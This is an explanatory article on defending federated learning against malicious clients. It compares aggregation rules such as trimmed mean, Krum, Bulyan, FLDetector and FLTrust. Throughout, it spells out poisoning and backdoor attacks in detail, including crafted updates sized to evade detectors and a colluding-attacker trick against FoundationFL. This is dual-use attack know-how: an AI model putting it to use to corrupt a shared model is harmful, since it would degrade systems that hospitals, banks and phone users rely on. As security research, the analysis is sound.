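# What a federated learning server knows, and which defences that allows

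## What the server receives and what it may know

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. Google trains the next-word predictor of its Gboard keyboard this way, Apple uses the method for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank, a Chinese bank, uses it to predict credit risk. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from the photos and typed text on people's phones without copying either to a data centre.

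Both the clients and the server can misbehave. A client may send a false contribution to corrupt the shared model, and the server cannot check that contribution against the client's data because it never receives the data. The server may also try to infer private facts from what clients send. In the milder version of this threat, the server is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol and then studies whatever it has received. A server that can inspect every contribution can compare them and discard the suspicious ones, but it can also search them for traces of the training data.

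### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It runs in rounds, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides into five steps: the server selects some clients, sends them the current model, waits while each one trains, aggregates what they return, and updates the shared model with the result.

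Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples that the participating clients have between them. The client starts from $w_t$ and makes one or more passes over its data by stochastic gradient descent. That is, it takes a small batch $b$ of examples, moves the parameters a short step against the gradient of the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, and repeats with the next batch. It finishes with parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ of its own. The client update is the difference between these and the parameters it started from, and the server adds the weighted mean of the updates to the old model:

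$$\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

The weights add up to one, so averaging the clients' full parameters gives the same answer, and McMahan and colleagues wrote it that way. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mean with a general function, the aggregation rule. Many defences against corrupt clients amount to a different choice of this rule. In an older variant, federated SGD, each client sends a single gradient without further local training. McMahan and colleagues report that federated averaging cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with federated SGD.

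An update can reveal a good deal about the raw data it was computed from. McMahan and colleagues note in a footnote that if a language model represents text only by which words occur in it, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user has typed. They add that the sum of many gradients from a dense neural network is harder to attack, though attacks are still possible. The paper that named federated learning therefore already contained a reason to hide individual updates from the server.

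### How one client can control the mean

The mean has a weakness that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove in a single line. Take $n$ clients with equal weights, and let $V_1, \dots, V_{n-1}$ be the honest updates. The last client wants the mean to equal some vector $U$ of its own choosing. It sends

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i ,$$

and when the server adds up all $n$ vectors and divides by $n$, the honest updates cancel and $U$ remains. Suppose nine honest clients send the value 1 for some parameter and the tenth wants a mean of −5. It sends −59. The total is then −50, and the mean is −5.

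The same attack works on any weighted sum that gives the attacker a nonzero weight, so weighting clients by the size of their data does not help. To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker must know what the other clients sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. Without that knowledge, it can still move the mean as far as it likes by sending an enormous vector, but less precisely. The server could prevent this by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but, according to the proof, it would first need a way to identify the attacker.

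A server that inspects individual updates can easily spot a value of −59 among nine ones. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists several subtler attacks that keep every coordinate within a plausible range, or keep the distance to honest updates small, and still degrade the model. A server that sees every update can therefore detect some attacks but may miss others.

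### Poisoning, and honest clients that look odd

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through false data or false updates. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compares the result to a denial of service, which a company might inflict on a competitor's system. A targeted attack changes the model's output only on chosen inputs.

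A backdoor attack is a targeted attack in which the chosen inputs usually contain a trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. Some backdoors need no mark, in which case the model misclassifies every green car. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Khan and colleagues treat backdoors as a subtype of targeted attack.

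Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only some inputs. That is fair if strength is measured by lost accuracy, but the limited effect also makes targeted attacks harder to defend against. Avent and colleagues report that defences built against untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones. They cite an experiment in which an attacker with 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server.

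Attacks also differ in what the attacker tampers with. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Any poisoned dataset leads to some update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, add a hybrid category for attacks that do both, such as training on backdoored images and then scaling up the resulting update. The worst case is a Byzantine client, which may send anything. The term comes from distributed systems research and covers both faulty and malicious machines.

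Honest clients can look suspicious too. Each person's phone holds their own photos and messages, which do not represent the population, so the clients' datasets follow different distributions and are called heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues note that the loss on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss on everyone's data. When it is, honest updates point in different directions. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the extreme cases "benign outliers" and argues that defences which discard them also discard something the model needed to learn.

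### Cross-device and cross-silo systems

Most of the literature covers two kinds of deployment. One is the cross-silo system, which connects organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues say it typically has 2 to 100 clients, and *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also gives numbers up to a hundred. The server can address each client by name, and usually all clients take part in every round.

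A cross-device system connects phones or other small devices, and Avent and colleagues estimate that there could be up to ten billion of them. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, of which 5% or more are expected to drop out. It cannot select a particular device by identifier, and a given device will probably take part only once in training a model.

A server that sees every update from the same forty hospitals in each round can build up a record of how each one behaves, whereas with phones it sees different clients each time. An attacker who controls one client may have an insignificant effect among millions of phones, but one corrupt hospital in a group of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round.

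### Two axes of server knowledge

Khan and colleagues classify defences by how they process updates, what the server knows, and the phase of training in which they act. Another survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), instead groups defences by the threat they address, with one class for manipulated training data and another for malicious updates. That helps readers who know which attack to expect, but they first need to know which defences their system can run, and the server's knowledge determines that.

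Khan and colleagues classify the server's knowledge along two axes, data and updates. On the first, the server has either no data or a small dataset that it uses to judge what clients send. The best-known example of a server with data is *FLTrust* (2020), where the server itself collects a small, clean training set called the root dataset. On the second axis, the server sees either each client's complete update or a distilled form of it.

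The paper's table gives a few examples for each value but does not place every defence on both axes, so the placements below also draw on the paper's text.

| Defence | Data at the server | What the server sees of each client | What it does with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | None | Full update | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest |
| Krum | None | Full update | Picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours |
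| FLDetector | None | Full update, over several rounds | Compares each update with a prediction from earlier rounds |
| *FLTrust* | Small root dataset | Full update | Weights each update by its similarity to the server's own |
| Sageflow | Small dataset | Full update | Weights each update by its loss on that dataset |
| Cronus | None | Soft labels | Aggregates the clients' predictions |

A soft label is a model's vector of class probabilities for one input, for example 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". None of the six defences combines a dataset at the server with a reduced view of the clients, though the axes allow that combination.

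Methods that assume "full knowledge" also differ in how much the server must store. Trimmed mean needs only the current round, while FLDetector needs the last few. FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, needs every update from the original training, which came to about 200 GB when Khan and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. They conclude that neither FLDetector nor FedRecover suits cross-device systems, where clients do not return often enough to leave a history.

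### Distilled knowledge and the sum of updates

Khan and colleagues classify Cronus and an older defence, Auror, inconsistently. In their table, they put both under "no-knowledge" of updates, which they define as the server not knowing the local model updates. In the text, they put both under "partial-knowledge" or "distilled-knowledge". The text's label is better, because a Cronus server receives each client's predictions separately and can compare clients with one another. The same passage contains a smaller mistake, giving a model's "output layers" as the example of distilled information. An output layer is a set of parameters, whereas Cronus clients send soft labels, which are predictions, and the two do not necessarily reveal the same things about private data.

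From here on, "distilled knowledge" means that the server sees a reduced form of each client's model. "No knowledge of individual updates" refers only to the aggregate-only view, in which the server learns the sum of the updates but no single update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, produces this view. The table has no row for the aggregate-only view, which is a little surprising because the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed include RoFL and EIFFeL, two defences designed to work with secure aggregation.

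The sum belongs in a separate category from distilled knowledge, although the server sees less in both cases, because a single sum leaves it no individual contributions to compare. One of the networks in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters. If 100 clients train it, a server with full knowledge receives 100 vectors of that length in each round. With secure aggregation, it learns only one vector of that length. If the clients instead send soft labels for 10,000 shared images in ten classes, the server receives 100 tables of 100,000 numbers each, which it can compare to find an outlier.

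The sum is also all a server needs to compute the mean, the rule that one client can control. Most robust rules need more. Krum compares distances between updates, and trimmed mean sorts their values, so a server cannot compute either from the sum alone. Defence is still possible. Avent and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that could let clients show that their updates stay within a size limit, and to a method that approximates a robust median by calling secure aggregation several times. When they wrote, it was unclear which other rules could be computed with secure aggregation.

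### Why the server never has the clients' data

The data axis stops at "partial" because of how federated learning is defined. In Avent and colleagues' definition, each client's raw data stays where it is and the server "never sees raw data". A server with full knowledge of the data could train the model itself in a data centre, without any client updates.

The restriction rules out many older defences. Some remove anomalous examples from the training set, while others shuffle data among the machines so that several repeat the same work and their results can be compared. Avent and colleagues explain that such methods assume access to client data, or to data that resembles it, and so do not apply directly.

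A root dataset is close to this boundary. *XFED* (2026) accepts that a trusted root dataset can help against model poisoning, but objects that it violates the principle that the server stores no client data. This objection is sound if the examples come from clients, but weaker if the server gathers or buys its own, as *FLTrust* proposes. Yan and colleagues point out that such examples must be close to the clients' data to be useful. Several recent defences, including *GShield* (2025) and *Fed-Credit* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024), avoid the issue by using no data at the server.

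Many defences also require the number of attackers, which the two axes leave out. Trimmed mean uses it to set how many extreme values to drop. Krum needs an upper limit $f$ on the number of Byzantine clients, and its guarantee holds only if $2f + 2 < n$. Yet Chen and colleagues list the number of malicious clients among the things a server does not know in practice, and *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption. The operator therefore has to guess, and risks letting attackers through if the guess is too low or discarding honest clients' updates if it is too high.

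### The attacker's knowledge is a separate matter

The literature uses "full knowledge" and "partial knowledge" for both attackers and servers, which can be confusing. Fang and colleagues say an attacker has full knowledge if it knows every client's training data and local model, and partial knowledge if it knows only those of the clients it controls. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses "partial knowledge" for an attacker that knows how many honest clients there are but not what they report. Khan and colleagues use "partial knowledge" in the same paper for both a server with a small dataset and an attacker that knows the aggregation rule but not the honest clients' gradients. Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the attacker and defender under separate headings.

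The server's knowledge does not determine the attacker's. A server may see every update while the attacker knows only its own few clients, and hiding updates from the server does not hide the shared model from a malicious client, which receives a copy in order to train. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker seldom has full knowledge, but assume it to estimate the most damage an attack could do. An attacker does not need full knowledge to succeed, however. The attack in *XFED* succeeded against five robust aggregation rules and three other defences without any information about the defence in use. In what follows, "full", "partial" and "distilled" knowledge refer to the server unless the text names the attacker.

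### The conditions under which researchers test defences

Khan and colleagues also recorded how the 50 surveyed papers tested their defences. About half the papers used data with the same distribution at every client. Around 40% trained with the slower federated SGD, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or swapped labels. Only 24% considered the cross-device setting, and 4% reported accuracy for individual clients. Most of the papers used a setting that gives the server full knowledge of updates, so the published evidence is most plentiful for small groups of similar clients whose updates the server can read.

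Only six of the 50 papers listed in the survey test solely on MNIST, while well over half use it alongside other datasets. The abstract's figure of around 30% for papers testing solely on MNIST is therefore wrong, and is more likely MNIST's share of all the dataset choices. Relying on MNIST is still a concern, because it can hide the damage an attack does. When Khan and colleagues attacked trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients under federated averaging, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

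## The case for seeing every update: defences that compare clients with one another

A server that receives every client's complete update can defend the shared model without collecting or labelling any data of its own. The server only replaces the mean with another aggregation rule, so clients train as before. These rules rely on most clients being honest and on honest clients sending similar updates. An update that could do serious damage should then stand out.

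Defences that compare clients with one another don't need a dataset at the server, as some other defences do. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that a suitable validation set is hard to obtain because a server can hardly know the distribution of its clients' data. A server that sees individual updates also knows which client sent an unusual one, so it can exclude that client from later rounds or ask it, if it is a hospital for example, to check its machines. Some rules that compare clients also have proofs that hold whatever the attackers send, even if they collude and know every honest update, as long as the attackers are few enough and the honest updates similar enough.

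### Median and trimmed mean

Suppose $n$ clients send updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, of which $f$ come from attackers. Each update is a list of $d$ numbers, one per model parameter, and $V_i[j]$ is the value that client $i$ sends for parameter $j$. The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately:

$$\mathrm{Med}[j] = \mathrm{median}\{V_1[j], \dots, V_n[j]\}.$$

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values and averages the set $U_j$ of clients that remain:

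$$\mathrm{Trim}[j] = \frac{1}{n-2c}\sum_{i \in U_j} V_i[j].$$

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 while an attacker sends 10. The mean is 2.84, more than twice what any honest client sent. The median is 1.1. With $c = 1$, the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 10 and averages the other three values, which also gives 1.1. The honest clients' own mean is 1.05, so both results are 0.05 too high, and they would be the same if the attacker sent a million.

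A rule can be immune to attackers and still be useless. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, give the example of a server that always outputs zero. They therefore asked how small the error of a robust rule can be. Suppose each client draws $s$ examples from the same distribution and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. For strongly convex problems, which have a single well-defined minimum, they show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

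$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}.$$

The term $1/\sqrt{ns}$ is the ordinary statistical error from learning on $ns$ examples, and $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$ is the unavoidable error that the attackers add. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and ten attackers, both terms equal 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error, ignoring constant factors. Yin and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The median adds a term of order $1/s$, which matters only if each client holds few examples relative to the number of clients.

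### Krum and Bulyan

Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's whole update. They first considered a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding attackers can defeat it. If five honest clients send 1 and one attacker sends 100, the other attacker can send 17.5, which is the mean of all seven values. The server picks 17.5 because the mean minimises the total squared distance.

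Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. For each client $i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$ and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum} = V_{i_*} \ \text{ with } \ i_* = \arg\min_i s(i),$$

where $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of those neighbours. The value 100 no longer affects the honest clients' scores, and the server picks 1. In the example with five clients, each client has two neighbours. The scores are 0.05 for 0.9, 0.02 for 1.0, 0.02 for 1.1, 0.05 for 1.2, and about 157 for 10. Krum therefore picks 1.0 or 1.1, and Blanchard and colleagues break the tie in favour of the client with the lower identifier.

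Krum keeps one update and discards those of every other client. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the best-scoring updates. Practitioners often prefer it, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their error bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than their bounds for Krum, and are better in realistic cases.

Krum's reliance on total distance leaves another gap. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of 10,000 parameters. The distance between them is 1. An attacker can copy an honest update and move a single parameter by 1, a hundred times the normal difference, while staying just as close. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to close this gap by combining a distance-based rule with a coordinate-wise one. The server applies Krum repeatedly,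 each time moving the winner into a selection set $S$, until $S$ holds $n-2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4f$ values in $S$ that lie nearest to their median:

$$\mathrm{Bulyan}[j] = \frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{i \in N_j} V_i[j],$$

where $N_j$ is the set of clients in $S$ that sent those values. With seven clients and one attacker, the selection set holds five updates, and the server averages three values per parameter. The single parameter that the attacker moved by 1 would now fall outside the average.

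The rules differ in how many attackers they can tolerate.

| Rule | Condition on the number of attackers $f$ | Most attackers among 5 clients | Most attackers among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $f = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Median | $f < n/2$ | 2 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | $f \le c < n/2$ | 2 | 49 |
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ | 1 | 48 |
| Bulyan | $4f + 3 \le n$ | 0 | 24 |

Bulyan adds protection but tolerates half as many attackers as Krum, and it cannot handle the five-client example. Meeting the conditions in the table limits how far attackers can push the result, but it does not guarantee an accurate model. The limit depends on how widely the honest updates scatter.

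### FLDetector compares clients with their own past

Median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan use only the current round's updates. *FLDetector* (2022) proposes using updates from several rounds to identify and remove malicious clients. Its motivation is that robust aggregation rules withstand only a small number of attackers in practice.

An honest client computes its update from the same data each time, so its update should change in a predictable way as the shared model changes. An attacker who invents a new false update in each round will usually break the pattern. As Khan and colleagues describe the method, the server predicts client $i$'s update in round $t$ as

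$$\hat V_i^{\,t} = V_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model and $\hat H^t$ estimates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move. The full Hessian of a neural network would be far too large to store. The server instead uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the product $\hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$ from the changes in the model and in the updates over the last few rounds.

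The distance between a client's predicted and actual update gives a suspicion score for that round. The server collects these scores over recent rounds and checks whether they form separate clusters. If they do, it labels the cluster with the higher average score malicious, stops training, removes those clients and starts again.

### Small shifts in many parameters

All five defences look for updates that differ noticeably from what the server expects. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious damage without sending such an update. The attack moves every parameter by a small amount, within the normal variation among honest clients. If the clients' data follow the same distribution, the attacker can estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter from the clients it controls, without seeing the honest updates.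 All of its clients then send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$.

The choice of $z$ depends on the number of attackers. In an example from the paper, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. To control the median, the attacker needs 26 values at or beyond its own, so two honest clients' values must lie further out. Baruch and colleagues reason that two is 4% of 50 and that 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so they set $z = 1.75$.

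That calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because only 26 of the 50 clients are honest. At 1.75 standard deviations, the chance that at least two of the 26 lie further out is about 28%, not the "high probability" that the paper states. But at one standard deviation, the chance is about 93%. Baruch and colleagues found that a shift of this size was sometimes enough to control training, so the error only slightly weakens their case.

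The same update can also defeat Krum. Suppose honest updates vary independently around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, while the squared distance from the attacker's update to an honest one is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. If $z$ is less than 1, the attacker's update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum will tend to select it.

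Small shifts add up across many parameters. In the previous section's network of 1,663,370 parameters, shifting every parameter by $\sigma$ moves the model a distance of about $1{,}290\,\sigma$, because distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, 20% of clients were enough to lower accuracy on CIFAR10 by 50%. The attack also planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR10 models without reducing their accuracy on ordinary images. These results date from 2019 and concern small image classifiers, but later evaluations use the attack as a baseline.

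Theory points to the same difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum is robust if $2f + 2 < n$ and the true gradient $g$ satisfies

$$\lVert g \rVert > \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt d\,\sigma .$$

For 100 clients and 20 attackers, their formula gives $\eta \approx 36$, so the proof covers only gradients more than 36 times as long as the typical distance between an honest update and the gradient. Larger batches help, because quadrupling the batch size halves $\sigma$. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the proof eventually stops applying, even without an attack.

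The median and trimmed mean have a related problem, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). If we assume only that the covariance of honest gradients is bounded, these rules have an unavoidable error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$, whereas the best possible error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$. The paper proposes estimators that reach the better rate. The factor of $\sqrt d$ therefore comes from treating each parameter separately, and a server can avoid it by comparing whole updates in a more sophisticated way.

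### Attacks that target a particular rule

Later attackers treated the choice of update as an optimisation problem. The 2019 attack by Fang and colleagues, which Khan and colleagues call Stat-Opt, computes the mean of the honest updates and pushes against the sign of each of its parameters, with a strength tailored to the rule in use. Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr, who are also co-authors of Khan's paper, designed an attack that the paper calls Dyn-Opt. It starts from the honest mean $\bar V$ and sends

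$$V_{\text{mal}} = \bar V + \gamma p,$$

where $p$ is a harmful direction that depends on the data and $\gamma$ is the largest value that still gets past the rule. The attacker solves for $\gamma$ again in every round, so a rule that becomes stricter as training progresses does not leave the attack behind.

Combining rules does not reliably stop such attacks. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) compared Bulyan with its two components, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and found that it did worse than either against *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Sum, a version of the Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attack that works without knowledge of the server's rule. The paper attributes this to Bulyan's selection stage, which can remove honest clients. With 50 clients and ten attackers, the selection stage keeps 30 updates. If all ten malicious updates survive, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 33%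 before the server computes any average. Bulyan's worst case was steadier, however, because an attack that completely defeats one component may not defeat the other.

### Trimmed mean under stronger tests

In the tests of trimmed mean mentioned in the previous section, Khan and colleagues used the Stat-Opt attack and assumed the attacker knew the rule and every honest update. They give the small loss on MNIST as less than 1% in one place and as a drop from 98% to 96% in another. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, accuracy fell from 82% to 66% when 60 of the 300 clients were malicious, and most clients ended up below the 66% average.

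The training algorithm also matters. An earlier study that trained on MNIST with federated SGD for 2,000 rounds found that the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds, and the attack cut accuracy by two points. They conclude that fast training leaves the attacker less time. This is plausible, but they tuned federated averaging for higher accuracy while keeping earlier settings for federated SGD, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

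To measure the effect of heterogeneity, they divided FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, among 100 clients in two ways. The grouped split assigns clients to groups that each receive extra examples of one class, and a higher parameter makes the groups differ more. The Dirichlet split draws each client's mixture of classes at random, and a lower parameter makes the clients differ more. The table gives accuracy with trimmed mean.

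| Split of the data | Without attack | Under Stat-Opt | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, 0.1 (similar clients) | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Grouped, 0.9 (different clients) | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 (milder differences) | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, 0.1 (stronger differences) | 86% | 59% | 27 |

Under the Dirichlet split, greater heterogeneity lowers accuracy by only two points without an attacker, but it more than triples the damage from the attack. Dyn-Opt lowered accuracy even further, to 51%, in the most heterogeneous case. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference between the splits to clients in the same group having nearly identical data. Under the Dirichlet split, honest updates are spread more evenly, which makes a false update harder to detect. An operator who tests a defence only on the grouped split could therefore considerably overestimate how well it works.

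Overall accuracy can also hide damage. In another test on CIFAR10, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from every class but one. The Stat-Opt attack then reduced overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, while the average of the ten classes' accuracies fell from 52% to 27%. Overall accuracy stayed higher because the common class still reached 64%.

### FLDetector under an attack designed for it

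Khan and colleagues first tested FLDetector on datasets with slight noise added to the images or labels. It made no mistakes on MNIST or FashionMNIST. On FEMNIST, it flagged no clients, so it missed every malicious one.

Their explanation is that FEMNIST's honest updates lie far apart, which gives malicious ones room to blend in. This would directly explain a failure of trimmed mean or Krum, but FLDetector compares each client with its own history. A more direct cause may be that FLDetector uses the same Hessian estimate to predict every client's update. If clients' data differ a lot, that estimate will predict many honest clients' updates badly, and their suspicion scores will look like those of attackers. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers, and likewise attributed this to heterogeneous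 data.

They then designed an adaptive attack, meaning one built to evade this particular defence. The malicious client computes the update that FLDetector will predict for it and adds a harmful perturbation $P$:

$$V_i^{\,t} = V_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) + P .$$

The server's prediction error for this client then equals the length of $P$. The attacker sets that length to the average prediction error across clients, so its suspicion score looks ordinary. The next table shows the results with 20% malicious clients.

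| Dataset | Honest clients removed, federated SGD | Attackers missed, federated SGD | Honest clients removed, federated averaging | Attackers missed, federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

FLDetector can increase the attackers' share of the remaining clients. On MNIST with federated SGD, it removes 36 of 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers, which raises the attackers' share from 20% to 31%. On FashionMNIST, also with federated SGD, it removes 14 of 20 attackers but also about 50 honest clients, so the attackers' share falls only to about 17%. According to the paper's text, some attackers escaped in every case except one, but its full table shows two exceptions, both on CIFAR10 with federated SGD. In those two cases, FLDetector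 removed every attacker but also 21% and 37% of the honest clients.

These rates measure evasion, not how much a perturbation of that size harms the model. The attacker also needs other clients' updates to compute the average prediction error, and an attacker without them would have to estimate it. Still, the results are a serious problem for a method meant to identify individual malicious clients, because a hospital that the server wrongly excludes loses all influence on the model.

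Detection mistakes also affect later repairs with FedRecover. When Khan and colleagues assumed that detection missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest clients, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy, against 82% without an attack. Even without these mistakes, it fell short on harder tasks, by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR10. In one comparison, retraining with the honest clients for the same number of exact client updates gave about 80% accuracy, against 76% for FedRecover.

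### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) also says that existing detectors often mistake honest clients for attackers, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. To address this, its method, SafeFL, has the server generate a dataset for testing updates, so it loses the advantage of needing no data.

FoundationFL, the method of Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, keeps the median and trimmed mean but changes what goes into them. For each parameter, the server records the largest and smallest value that any client sent, which gives two extreme vectors, $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$. It then scores each client by its distance to the nearer of the two:

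$$s_i = \min\{\lVert V_i - V_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert V_i - V_{\min}\rVert\}.$$

The server takes the update with the highest score, adds several copies of it to the clients' updates, and applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged set. The copies reduce the variation that attackers exploit. (One sentence in the paper says that a high score suggests malice, which contradicts the method, since the server copies the highest-scoring update.) The paper proves convergence under assumptions it describes as mild, and reports that the method did considerably better than existing robust rules in tests with twelve attacks.

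The selection step looks vulnerable to collusion, though. In the example with updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, the extremes are 0.9 and 10, and the update furthest from both is 1.2. Copying it moves the median from 1.1 to 1.2, slightly further from the honest mean. Two attackers can move the median much more. Suppose five honest clients send 1 and the attackers send 100 and 50.5. The plain median is 1, but 50.5 gets the highest score because it is halfway between the extremes, and if the server adds four copies of it, the median becomes 50.5. This is close to the trick that led Blanchard and colleagues to reject the simpler version of Krum. FoundationFL's threat model allows it, because the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update. An operator should test this case before relying on the method.

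The attack in *XFED* works without any collusion. Its authors argue that coordinating thousands of compromised phones is costly and easy to detect, so each of their attackers acts alone and sees only its own data and the shared models it receives. The attacker computes an honest update $V$ and moves it backwards by a distance $\mu$:

$$V_{\text{mal}} = V - \mu\,\frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}.$$

To stay inconspicuous, the attacker needs to know how much honest updates usually differ. The attacker estimates this from the changes in the shared model between rounds, assuming that after enough rounds these changes are about as large as the differences between honest clients. For each parameter, the attacker takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores outliers. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$.

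The next table gives results on CIFAR10 with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removes.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Lost to *A Little Is Enough* | Lost to the 2019 Fang attack | Lost to *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.5% | 38.9 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
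| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 21.9 |

Robust rules clearly help. Under the *XFED* attack, accuracy falls to 10% with the mean, which is what random guessing achieves with ten classes, but stays at about 60% with Multi-Krum. But a loss of 20 to 50 points would make most applications unusable, and the robust rules also lower accuracy by four to six points when nobody attacks. The clients' data in this test follow the same distribution, so heterogeneity cannot explain the failures. *XFED* claims that its attack beats all others by a wide margin in almost every case, but in these results the older Fang attack does more damage to the median. Still, isolated attackers with no knowledge of the defence come strikingly close to an attack with access to the rule and the other compromised clients' updates.

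*FLTrust*, which relies on a root dataset, lost 8.8 points to *XFED* on the same task, the smallest loss among the ten aggregation rules and defences tested.

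## The case for a small trusted dataset at the server

*FLTrust* did best in that test because its server can compare clients with its own estimate of which way the model should move, rather than only with one another. The server makes this estimate by training on a few trusted examples. The method does not depend on knowing the number of attackers, who could in principle be the majority. However, the server still has to see every client's full update.

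### How FLTrust weighs the updates

In each round, the server trains the current model on its root dataset exactly as a client would, which gives it an update of its own, $g_0$. It then gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

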